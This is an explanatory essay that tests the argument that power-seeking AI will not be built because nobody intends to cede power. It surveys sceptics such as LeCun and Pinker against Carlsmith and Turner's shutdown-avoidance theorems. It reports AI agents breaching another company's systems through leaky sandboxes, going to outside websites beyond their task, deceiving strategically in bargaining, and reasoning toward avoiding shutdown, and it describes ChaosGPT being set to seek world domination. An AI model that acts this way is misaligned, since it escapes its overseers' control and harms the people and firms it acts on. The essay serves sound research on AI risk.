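# Will power-seeking AI be built if nobody intends to cede power to machines?

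## The argument that nobody wants power-seeking AI, so nobody will build it

Power-seeking AI is artificial intelligence that acts to gain or keep power its developers and users did not mean it to have. Researchers who worry about the long-term effects of AI see it as one of the main ways people could lose control of AI. A capable enough system might acquire money, computing resources, access to other machines or influence over people, and then resist attempts to take these away. But firms want software that does what its buyers ask, governments want to go on governing, and hardly anyone wants to take orders from a machine. A natural reply to the worry is therefore that power-seeking AI will never be built, because nobody has a motive to build it.

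Call this reply the *argument from intentions*. It needs more than the observation that people like being in charge. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Humans and firms do not intend to cede power to machines.
2. They therefore have no reason to want systems that seek power.
3. A system has only the aims its developers chose, or they find and remove the others before release.
4. If no single actor cedes power, power is not ceded.
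5. A released system stays as it was released.

Conclusion: nobody will build or use power-seeking AI.

This is a reconstruction, because people who make the argument mostly assert the first three premises and leave the last two unstated. The conclusion does not follow without those two. Without premise 4, humanity could lose control through many small decisions, none of which amounts to handing it over. Without premise 5, an outsider could make a harmless product harmful after its makers had finished with it. Premise 3 also combines two claims, that developers choose the aims and that developers catch the mistakes, and somebody could believe either without the other.

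### What the words mean

*Power* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through resources, access, influence or freedom from interference. A bank balance and an administrator's password are both power in this sense. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses the word in nearly the same way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), to mean the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment.

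An *agent* is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal over many steps. A system that writes a business plan in order to make money, then registers the company and places the orders, is an agent, unlike a chatbot that just writes the plan on request. Carlsmith's test is whether a system makes and executes plans based on a model of the world. He includes MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, but excludes thermostats and forest fires, which bring about certain outcomes quite reliably but don't plan. For Carlsmith, it is enough that people can predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a planner, even if nothing inside it resembles human desire. Words like "want" and "try", when they refer to AI below, mean only that.

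An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve another goal. If someone buys a plane ticket to New York to visit their sister, the visit is a final goal and buying the ticket is an instrumental one.

A system is *misaligned* when its aims differ from those its developers meant it to have. Misalignment is different from incompetence. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price was, Carlsmith says, at least trying to do the right thing. He compares misalignment to an employee who steals from the company, and incompetence to one who gives a poor presentation. Not every misaligned system seeks power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the harm doesn't spread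 beyond the grid. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it.

### Three things called "power-seeking AI"

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "power-seeking" for three different properties. A system may be *able* to gain power because it is good at hacking, persuasion or making money, whether or not it ever does these things unasked. It may *tend* to gain power, picking up access or resources that nobody meant it to have while it does an ordinary task. Or it may have power as a *goal* in itself.

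Carlsmith is concerned with the tendency. He mentions that an agent could come to value power for itself, for example because having power went along with good performance in training, but he sets that possibility aside. "Power-seeking" below also means the tendency, unless otherwise noted. Evidence against one of the three properties may not count against the other two. For example, proving that no machine will ever value power for itself would do little to rule out the others.

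Machines *taking* power is also different from humans *ceding* it. An agent that copies itself onto an outside server without permission takes power. An investment fund that lets software allocate its capital cedes power, as does a ministry that lets a model decide benefit claims. The argument from intentions starts from the claim that nobody means to cede power and concludes that nobody will build machines that take it. Its middle premises have to connect the two, because machines could take power that nobody meant to cede.

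### The sceptics' case

The best-known advocate of the argument is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people fear intelligent machines because intelligence and dominance went together in our own evolution, as intelligence helped individuals among violent primates win rank and reproduce. But they say intelligence is only the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. Natural selection gave animals their survival instincts. AI systems never went through it, they argue, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

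Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent species. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Males of both species sometimes fight over mates, which suggests to them that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The biology is a good reason to doubt that a machine would crave power for its own sake, but it doesn't settle whether a machine with a quite different goal would collect power along the way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised this point when LeCun shared the article on Facebook, in an exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell's example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stay switched on because it can't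 fetch coffee when it is off. In the version reposted by the French site Parlons Futur, Russell stresses that the robot needs "no desire for power, no built-in emotions, no built-in survival instinct". LeCun rejects the inference. The general thesis that a few instrumental goals serve almost any final goal is called *instrumental convergence*, and a later section examines how far it holds.

The claim about natural selection has also become weaker since 2019, because language models learn by imitating huge quantities of human writing. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, observes in a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* that self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are pervasive themes in that writing. A model might therefore pick up these tendencies from the text even though it never evolved.

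Zador and LeCun accept that AI can do harm. They expect people to turn it into weapons, and they can imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, though even those robots "will remain under our command". So they accept that people will build machines able to gain power, but deny that the machines would gain it for themselves.

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, takes much the same view in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an adapted extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", he writes, and an intelligence that people designed could as easily be like the shmoo, a comic-strip creature that barbecues itself for hungry humans. His advice about a malevolent computer that nobody can switch off is "Don't build one." He adds that engineers develop AI in small steps, design it to satisfy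 many conditions at once, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it for safety. For a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam to flood a town, he says, humans would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine yet "so moronic" that they put it in charge of everything before testing it. The machine would also have to be brilliant yet unable to understand a simple request.

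This is the inspection half of premise 3, and it is right for most technology, such as bridges. It is less reassuring if tests catch only some of the faults, or if a system gains responsibilities one at a time, so that nobody ever faces a decision as large as whether to give it control. Part of Pinker's evidence is also out of date. In 2018 he could write that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab, but the record is no longer clean. In July 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, although this was not a takeover of a lab.

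LeCun was unmoved by the incident. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such events are "totally preventable" and that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have kept the agents away from outside systems. He may well be right about the cause. If so, agents that were only doing their assigned job gained access to another company's machines, which OpenAI had built the sandboxes to prevent. That counts as power-seeking on the definition above, and it required no desire to dominate. LeCun's explanation is consistent with machines having no will of their own, but it somewhat weakens the claim that developers' intentions are enough to prevent power-seeking.

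His longer-term answer is to build different machines. In a social media post covered in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he grants that AI will surpass humans in every domain, but predicts that people will design it to be "like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member", with humans dictating its goals. In his slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024), he says he wants future systems to be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". (Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts an existing model's behaviour.) A personal blog post, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), reproduces a statement that appears to be his. It recommends systems that can "do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", with safety guardrails as constraints they must obey.

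If engineers could build such a system, the construction half of premise 3 would be true of it, at least for its final goals. But the system is only planned, and the language models that companies sell today get their behaviour largely from the fine-tuning LeCun hoped to do without. He also defends those models. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, written for the Korean outlet iNews24, 박 (2026) reports that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction at an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026 and said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He also said that AI development is safer than building jet aircraft, provided that proper safety standards are in place. The comparison depends on that condition. Aircraft are safe because regulators and manufacturers spent decades finding out how they fail, and that work was necessary even though the first designers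 presumably had good intentions.

LeCun's phrasing, "*We* will design AI", also assumes that humanity is a single designer with a single plan. Many companies and governments build AI in competition with each other, and premise 4 is the claim that this makes no difference.

### Carlsmith's argument for the opposite conclusion

Carlsmith wrote his report while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and it remains one of the most careful statements of the other side. He argues from six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. (1) It will become possible and affordable to build agents that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, hacking and persuasion, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect their plans. (2) There will be strong incentives to build and use these agents, chiefly because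 planning is useful. (3) It will be much harder to build agents that would never seek unintended power on any input they meet in use than to build agents that would seek it but still look attractive enough to release. (4) Some released systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage. (5) This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. (6) That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, and in April 2021 he put the probability of all six being true at about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

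No step in Carlsmith's argument requires anyone to intend to cede power. His third premise is the one that conflicts with the argument from intentions, and in discussing it he concedes some points to the sceptics. He thinks the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, is suggestive but far from conclusive, partly because people will control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He also expects training to select strongly against power-seeking that developers can observe. That leaves power-seeking they don't observe, either because it appears only in situations they never tested or because the system hides it. Pinker thinks good engineering will deal with this too, but Carlsmith is not convinced.

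Even at 10%, Carlsmith thinks such a catastrophe probably won't happen. He and LeCun disagree mainly over whether the risk is big enough to worry about.

### People who do want it

Premise 1, that humans and firms do not intend to cede power to machines, is false if it means all of them. In April 2023 an anonymous YouTube user set up ChaosGPT, an AI agent with the mission of destroying humanity (Inquirer Technology, *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”*, 2023). According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the agent was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a program that prompts a language model repeatedly so that it works through a task by itself. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the user reached through the company's official interface. The user gave the agent the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and further goals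 that included world domination and immortality, then let it run without pausing for human approval.

The results were feeble. The agent searched Google for the most destructive weapon ever made and found the Tsar Bomba, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then generated the conclusion that it needed more power to get such a weapon, settled on manipulating people by legal means, and posted on Twitter. Know Your Meme records that it also tried and failed to recruit other AI tools. The user may have meant it as a joke, and an agent running on GPT-3.5 could hardly have been more than that. Still, one person with an ordinary account instructed an agent to seek power over everybody, and the main obstacle was the weakness of the model, not good intentions at OpenAI.

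A more serious exception is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to digital intelligence, or to technologically augmented humans, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. Sutton encourages people to feel good about this. In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and at an event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* he proposed that humans should not resist its rise. He is not quite alone. In *Humanity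 Never Had Control in the First Place*, Daniel Faggella interviewed Sutton for a series about how to define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity.

Patel accepted the four steps but was not comforted. He pointed out that future Nazis would be humans too, and that kinship would be no reason to hand them power. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the world as it is, and he agreed that any change should be voluntary. It is hard to see how a transition can be both inevitable and voluntary, and the interview does not resolve this. Sutton's last step is the opposite of what LeCun and Pinker believe about intelligence and dominance, and he gave little argument for it. Defenders of the argument from intentions should worry more about his first step, which is a reason to doubt premise 4 even if every human being is determined to stay in control.

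So there are exceptions, and they are not all cranks. Sutton also works at Keen Technologies, which aims to build general-purpose AI. But a case for concern that depended on a prankster and a few philosophically minded researchers would be weak. It is fairer to the sceptics to grant premise 1 from here on and assume that everyone who builds, sells or buys AI wants people to stay in charge.

That leaves four premises. The next section tests premise 2 by examining whether buyers who want to keep control might still want systems that are good at gaining power. Premise 3 takes four sections because a system can depart from its developers' choices in two ways. The sections on instrumental convergence, self-preservation and the shutdown experiments cover systems that pursue a goal their developers chose by means they never considered. Another section covers systems that acquire goals in training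 that nobody chose. The section on competition then covers premise 4, and the one on hacking covers premise 5.

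## Why buyers may want systems that are good at gaining power

Premise 2 is that people who don't intend to cede power have no reason to want systems that seek it. If "seek power" means going after power that nobody meant the system to have, the premise is nearly a truism, because hardly anyone wants software that will disobey them. But the argument from intentions also needs the premise to explain why dangerous systems won't exist, and buyers' dislike of disobedience doesn't explain that. A sales director who fully intends to stay in charge may still want an agent that takes customers from rivals, and a general may want one that breaks into enemy networks. These buyers want systems that are good at gaining power, and they expect to keep the power those systems gain.

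Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) write in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that a system that acquires power can be more useful than one that doesn't, which gives some people a reason to build and deploy it. They add that political leaders see a strategic advantage in having the most powerful AI, and cite Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Putin presumably meant a human ruler, so a leader who believes him has a motive to buy systems that are very good at gaining power, but no motive to cede power to them.

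### Carlsmith on the demand for planners

Carlsmith's argument for the opposite conclusion also includes a claim about incentives, and he uses the word broadly. If people pay well for tables and the cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood, he would say there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would pay just as much for a fire-resistant one. So he doesn't have to claim that anyone values the dangerous property itself.

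Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect capable planning agents, and the one he trusts most is that planning is useful. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a war all involve choosing actions for their likely results, often in situations too new or too complicated for much trial and error. A realistic picture of who controls what also helps with such work. A system with that picture could work out about as well as a person how more computing power would help it, or what would happen if it tried to stop people switching it off. Carlsmith thinks planning may help even systems that only answer questions, since they have to choose which data to gather and which line of reasoning to follow. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says that customers want to be at their destination without doing any driving, rather than to get good advice about which route to drive.

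Available techniques may also favour systems that plan. Most useful tasks probably come with little training data, so the cheapest way to automate many of them may be to train one system to understand the world broadly, then adapt it to each job. Training a system on internet text also makes it hard to keep the system ignorant of its strategic situation. This part of the argument has held up well since 2021. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models from a single family, Qwen2.5, on grid puzzles, web browsing and airline customer service, without building a separate system for each.

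Finally, systems may start to plan as a by-product of becoming more sophisticated. Developers who train a system hard on a task that looks nothing like planning, such as predicting text, might end up with a system that plans internally, and might not be able to tell. This argument is more speculative than the one about usefulness, and Carlsmith puts less weight on it. He says he would find it a substantial comfort if systems that plan turned out not to be uniquely useful for the tasks people care about.

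### Rewarding a machine for keeping its options open

Some researchers deliberately build machines to seek options, using a measure called *empowerment*. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use a corkscrew to illustrate the value of being prepared for needs we can't yet name. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they can say so without imagining every way their lives might go.

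Formally, empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what its sensors register afterwards:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t; S_{t+1})$$

Here $A_t$ is the action, $S_{t+1}$ is the next sensor reading, and $I$ is their mutual information, or how much knowing one tells you about the other. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its action. When each action has only one possible outcome, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

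Salge and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a grid. It can step north, south, east or west, or stay put, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. On open floor it can be in any of five squares after one move, which gives $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. In a dead end, three of the four steps hit walls, so it can only stay or back out, which gives 1 bit. The gap widens over two moves. On open floor, the agent has 25 sequences of actions, which lead to 13 squares (3.70 bits). At the end of a straight corridor, it can reach only three (1.58 bits).

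An agent that acts to raise this number will walk out of the dead end without anyone giving it a destination. This appeals to engineers because they can get sensible-looking behaviour, such as balancing a pole, before they have specified a task. An agent with only one reachable state scores zero. Salge and colleagues equate zero with the agent's death and point out that an agent maximising empowerment will therefore be averse to dying. Other researchers have since trained agents using related measures as a reward, some to make them explore and some to make them assist people.

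So some people do have a reason to reward power in the broad sense. Still, nobody is likely to sell a pure empowerment-maximiser, because it won't enter a dead end even when what its owner wants is there. The empowerment measure can also misjudge control. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives examples in which two positions get equal scores although one leaves the agent more say over what happens later.

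Song and colleagues used language models to test whether agents with more empowerment are better at their jobs. On three of four groups of web tasks, estimated empowerment and performance rose together, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 (1 would mean an identical ordering). They found no such relationship on the fourth, online shopping, perhaps because the difficulty was in reasoning about prices. When the web tasks were pooled, the correlation was only 0.39.

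In their most relevant experiment, they removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in before it could do its work. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, did so in 137 of 182 runs when it had a memory of one step, and its estimated empowerment rose when it entered valid credentials. It failed without the memory, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini also failed. Song and colleagues present this as a case study in power-seeking, but the job required the login, so a user who wanted the work done needed an agent that could gain this power.

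Elsewhere in the same study, a Qwen model went to outside websites, including the real Reddit, in 40% of its runs on tasks set in a copy of Reddit. This raised its empowerment score but did not help with its task. A buyer would want a system to gain access that helps with its task, but not access like this.

### What happened when agents played for points

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early attempt to measure whether success and power go together. It consists of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes in total. In each scene the player reads a passage and picks an action from a list. Labels record what each action earns in the game and whether it involves things like deception, theft or killing.

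In the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a player's power score is the sum of four quantities over a playthrough: physical energy, money, influence on characters' well-being, and influence on social status. The benchmark averages these totals over several playthroughs. Any gain in these quantities counts as "power-seeking", even if everybody intended it.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared agents on ten of the games. They trained one by reinforcement learning purely to score points. Another, taken from Pan and colleagues, had an "artificial conscience". A classifier scored each available action for immorality, harm and power-seeking, and training subtracted a penalty from the value of any action that scored too high. Their own method leaves a points-trained agent unchanged and uses classifiers to shift its choices while it plays. In the table, an agent that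 picks actions at random scores 100 on power, violations and harm.

| Agent | Game points | Power | Ethical violations | Harm to other characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 163.7 | 162.1 | 176.6 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106.3 | 105.7 | 106.3 |
| Trained for points, then steered at half strength | 15.6 | 96.4 | 100.1 | 102.5 |
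| Language model (LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters) | 12.8 | 101.0 | 103.6 | 97.9 |

The agent trained for points alone scored more than twice the random agent's points, and its power was 64% higher. An owner who cared only about the score would have ended up with an agent that gathered power and mistreated people. But the conscience removed about nine-tenths of the extra power and reduced the points by only 7%. This favours the sceptics, because it suggests buyers could have most of the performance without most of the extra power. The loss of points depends heavily on the method, though. Steering at half strength, which needs no retraining, reduced the points by nearly half.

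The games are a weak guide to what companies would face. The game writers decided what earns points, and they may have rewarded villainy because it makes a better story. The power score is also a running total, so an agent may score higher just by getting further into a story. That can't be the whole explanation, since the agent with a conscience earned nearly as many points with far less power. Classifiers of this kind also need many labelled examples, which few real jobs supply. The language model barely beat random choice at anything, so its results are weak evidence about current models. *TextQuests* (2025) also scores progress and harm together, and tests language models on games that require long chains of reasoning about their own earlier moves.

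### Agents that run shops and strike bargains

Simulated businesses are closer to what a buyer would pay for. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a vending machine while a second agent simulates the physical work. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, managed the business well, including ordering new products from a vendor. Its shortest run had many problems that would have worried an owner, but a takeover attempt wasn't among them. The model couldn't get items into the machine, searched for a support team that doesn't exist, and emailed an "Executive Team" about imminent collapse. It then gave notice that the business had closed, and afterwards sent an emergency complaint about unauthorised fees.

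*AutoVend* (2026) sets a harder task, in which a network of machines draws on a shared warehouse and every restocking requires a paid visit. Four of the five language-model agents tested did worse than a rule-based program for inventory control. So even in 2026, a narrow tool was usually the better choice for this job. But restocking suits fixed rules unusually well, because the operator knows what has to happen and is mostly uncertain about how much to restock and when.

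In bargaining, the other side has its own plans and secrets. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studied language-model agents that bargained with incomplete information, and found strategic deception and other potentially unethical behaviours. The bargaining was simulated, but the paper warns that the same risk can arise outside simulation when people train and deploy agents to maximise financial gain.

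Observing that an agent lies doesn't show that lying is profitable. A test would have to compare the earnings of an agent that is free to lie with those of an equally capable agent that isn't. Even if lying were very profitable, the money would go to the agent's owner, who might have no complaint even though the customer would.

### Power for the user and power for the system

The sceptics' best objection to this reasoning is that demand for effective agents need not be evidence of demand for power-seeking ones. A lawyer who wins a large settlement gains money, which is power, but gains it for the client. People often hire aggressive lawyers without fearing that the lawyers will try to control them. A company could likewise want an agent that is tough with competitors but obedient to its owner, and LeCun's "non-dominating staff member" might be excellent at sales.

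Premise 2 seems right as a claim about motives, but systems with dangerous abilities can still be worth building even if buyers want to keep control. A lawyer who wins money for clients could use many of the same skills to embezzle it. The password that lets an agent administer a shop also lets it do other things to the shop. Whether the agent uses its access for the owner's benefit depends on its aims, so a defender of the argument from intentions has to rely more on premise 3.

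It can also be hard to say which gains the user meant the agent to make. Carlsmith discusses AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Its designers didn't foresee every move, but they intended its moves at a higher level, because they wanted it to play well. A buyer who tells an agent to raise profits is in a similar position. She may not have decided whether it should open an account with a new supplier or buy the supplier, and she pays for the agent partly so that she doesn't have to settle such things in advance. Carlsmith admits that the notion of intention gets vague in such cases. He finds it unclear, for example, how to classify designers who think a system will probably seek some power they don't want it to have, and release it anyway. He counts that power as unintended, but concedes that this isn't particularly principled. The case is important for premise 2 because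 those designers don't want a power-seeking system but still have a reason to sell one.

Developers might try to avoid the problem by rewarding the human's power instead of the machine's. They would then need a measure that tracks what the human cares about, and counting the human's options doesn't do this. A proof in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses an example that amounts to a person standing in a hub, with doors to several rooms and a board of lights. Each room is a goal the person might have. One assistant makes the light switches work but leaves the doors shut. Another disables the lights but opens the doors, so the person can reach the rooms.

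Suppose there are three rooms, ten lights and five moves. With the first assistant, the person can flip one of ten switches or wait at each move, which allows $11^5$ = 161,051 different histories, or 17.3 bits of empowerment. With the second assistant, the person can enter one of the three rooms at one of the five moves, or wait throughout, which allows 16 histories, or 4 bits. The first assistant therefore scores far higher, even though it prevents the person from reaching any goal.

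Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest limiting the machine's power directly. Under the *principle of least privilege*, borrowed from other safety-critical industries, an agent gets only the permissions and power its task requires. They also propose research on models that avoid power, for instance by having a second model predict how much power a task needs, or by penalising a model for seeking power. MACHIAVELLI's artificial conscience is a small working version of such a penalty. These proposals work best when somebody can say beforehand what a job needs, which is easy for restocking a vending machine but much harder for running a company.

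### Selling narrow tools instead

A more radical answer is that companies needn't sell general agents at all. The engineer Eric Drexler developed this alternative in 2019 under the name *Comprehensive AI Services*. In his picture, many services automate the economy. Each does a bounded task, and developers add new ones as needs arise. Together the services could do anything a general agent could, without any of them pursuing goals in the wider world. Buyers would get the usefulness that Carlsmith describes and would have little reason to accept the risk.

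Carlsmith concedes that some tasks, such as translating languages and classifying proteins, don't seem to require planning. He grants that specialisation has advantages in machines, as it does in factory workers, and that the dangers of planning agents are a reason to prefer something else. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. In 2021 it was unclear whether the programs that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though people might have expected both tasks to need high-level planning. Self-driving cars managed with little understanding of their surroundings. He also noted that most AI at the time wasn't agentic, which might be a clue to which kinds of AI would be in demand. That evidence is much weaker now that language-model agents are in practical use.

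His main reply is that narrow systems can be combined into a planner. For example, a company could automate the strategic work of a chief executive with four systems. One predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings. Another generates plans that the first rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the approved plan into tasks for further systems. None of the four alone has the goal of maximising earnings within the law, but the combination does, by design.

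Drexler's supporters can accept the example and still prefer the modular version, because people can inspect it at the points where its parts connect. A real panel of judges could replace the system that predicts their verdicts. Carlsmith agrees that this may be a useful check, but he expects pressure to remove it, since slow human judges would hold back an otherwise fast system and rivals might not wait for their own judges. He also warns that having a human perform one of the steps adds nothing to safety unless that person's work meaningfully constrains what the whole system does. Drexler disputes both the case for full automation and the claim that general planners are especially useful. On usefulness, Carlsmith replies that many of Drexler's arguments concern self-improving agents or agents with unbounded goals, and that his own argument doesn't need either.

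Drexler's side would need to show that collections of narrow services can match general agents on long and unfamiliar jobs at a similar cost, and that the connected services don't together act as a planner nobody designed. *AutoVend* is some evidence for the first claim, but only for a job in which rules already work well. Carlsmith's side would need to show that buyers lose a lot by doing without general planners, even after engineers have done their best with the alternatives. A fair test would give both kinds of system the same year of business decisions, cut back their permissions in steps, and record the profit lost at each step. If the loss were as small as the 7% of points lost with the artificial conscience in MACHIAVELLI, most companies that want to stay in control could probably afford the safer product.

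## Why power helps with almost any goal, and how far that goes

According to premise 3, developers choose a system's aims or catch the mistakes. One challenge to this premise applies even if they give an agent exactly the final goal they had in mind. The agent still has to work out the means, and if power is a good means to most ends, it may seek power that nobody thought to forbid.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve their own abilities and acquire resources, unless somebody deliberately counteracted those tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final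 goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Neither of them wrote much about power as such. But as the philosopher Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, most items on their lists are forms of power or ways to get it. Survival is one example, since an agent that is destroyed loses all power to pursue its goals.

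Bostrom's word "implying" covers a large step. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the thesis into two claims and adds a third that the case for catastrophe needs:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for many goals and in many situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
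- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Thorstad uses himself to show that people can find something useful without pursuing it without limit. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He thinks most normal people would find world domination rather unappealing, even if somebody offered it to them.

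The last steps of Carlsmith's argument depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The argument from intentions is easier to refute, because its conclusion is that nobody will build power-seeking AI on any scale. Goal Pursuit would be enough to refute it if the agents pursued some power that nobody meant them to have.

### The theorem about keeping options open

For years the case for Goal Pursuit rested on examples like Russell's coffee robot. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and four other computer scientists, was the first attempt to prove a general result about the best strategies. It was partly a response to LeCun, Zador, Pinker and others, who suspected that people worried about power-seeking were projecting human traits onto machines.

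The setting is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action that takes it to another state or back to the same one. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 measures the agent's patience, so a reward $n$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^n$. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total reward.

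Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they take many possible reward functions, work out how well an optimal agent starting there could do on each, and average the results:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward an agent can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. The fraction in front converts the total over all future time into a typical reward per step, which keeps the number finite for very patient agents.

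Their main example starts the agent at a point with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state, which the agent can't leave. The other two each lead to a room with two final states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in whichever state it prefers. In the left-hand room, it can't stay in one of the states, so if that state is the better one, the agent can be there only every other step. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The left-hand room has a power of 7/12 for a very patient agent.

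The theorem compares regions of this kind without assuming that rewards are independent. One region contains a copy of another if, after relabelling some states, the agent could do everything in the larger region that it could do in the smaller one. In that case, if a reward function makes the smaller region the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the larger region the better choice. So every reward function that favours the smaller region has a partner that favours the larger, and some that favour the larger have no such partner. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards over the states, which the larger region never loses. In this sense, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, and it also tends to bring the agent more power.

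That result holds for every discount rate, but it requires the regions to match closely. Another result requires much less symmetry, but applies only to agents patient enough to care just about their long-run average reward. These agents tend not to end up in any one state where they would stay forever. Programmers usually represent shutdown as such a state, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player next to a ghost can die at once or survive and reach thousands of other states where it could stay. Staying alive is better under most ways of assigning rewards, even though most of these ways look nothing like the game's real score.

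The counting is easiest to see in a smaller case. Let an agent choose between shutdown and $k$ other outcomes, all permanent, and draw each reward independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the $k+1$ outcomes is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With two alternatives to shutdown, the chance that shutdown is the agent's best option is one third. With 99 alternatives, it is one in a hundred. The agent has no survival instinct here, and shutdown is on average as rewarding as any other option. The best option is more likely to be among the alternatives because there are more of them.

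But the calculation applies only if nobody has influenced the rewards. Suppose the developers fix the reward for shutdown at 0.9 and leave the others as random numbers between 0 and 1. With $k$ alternatives, shutdown is best with probability $0.9^k$, which is 81% for two alternatives and first drops below half at seven. Setting this one reward therefore makes shutdown likely to be best when the agent has a few alternatives, but not when it has hundreds. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

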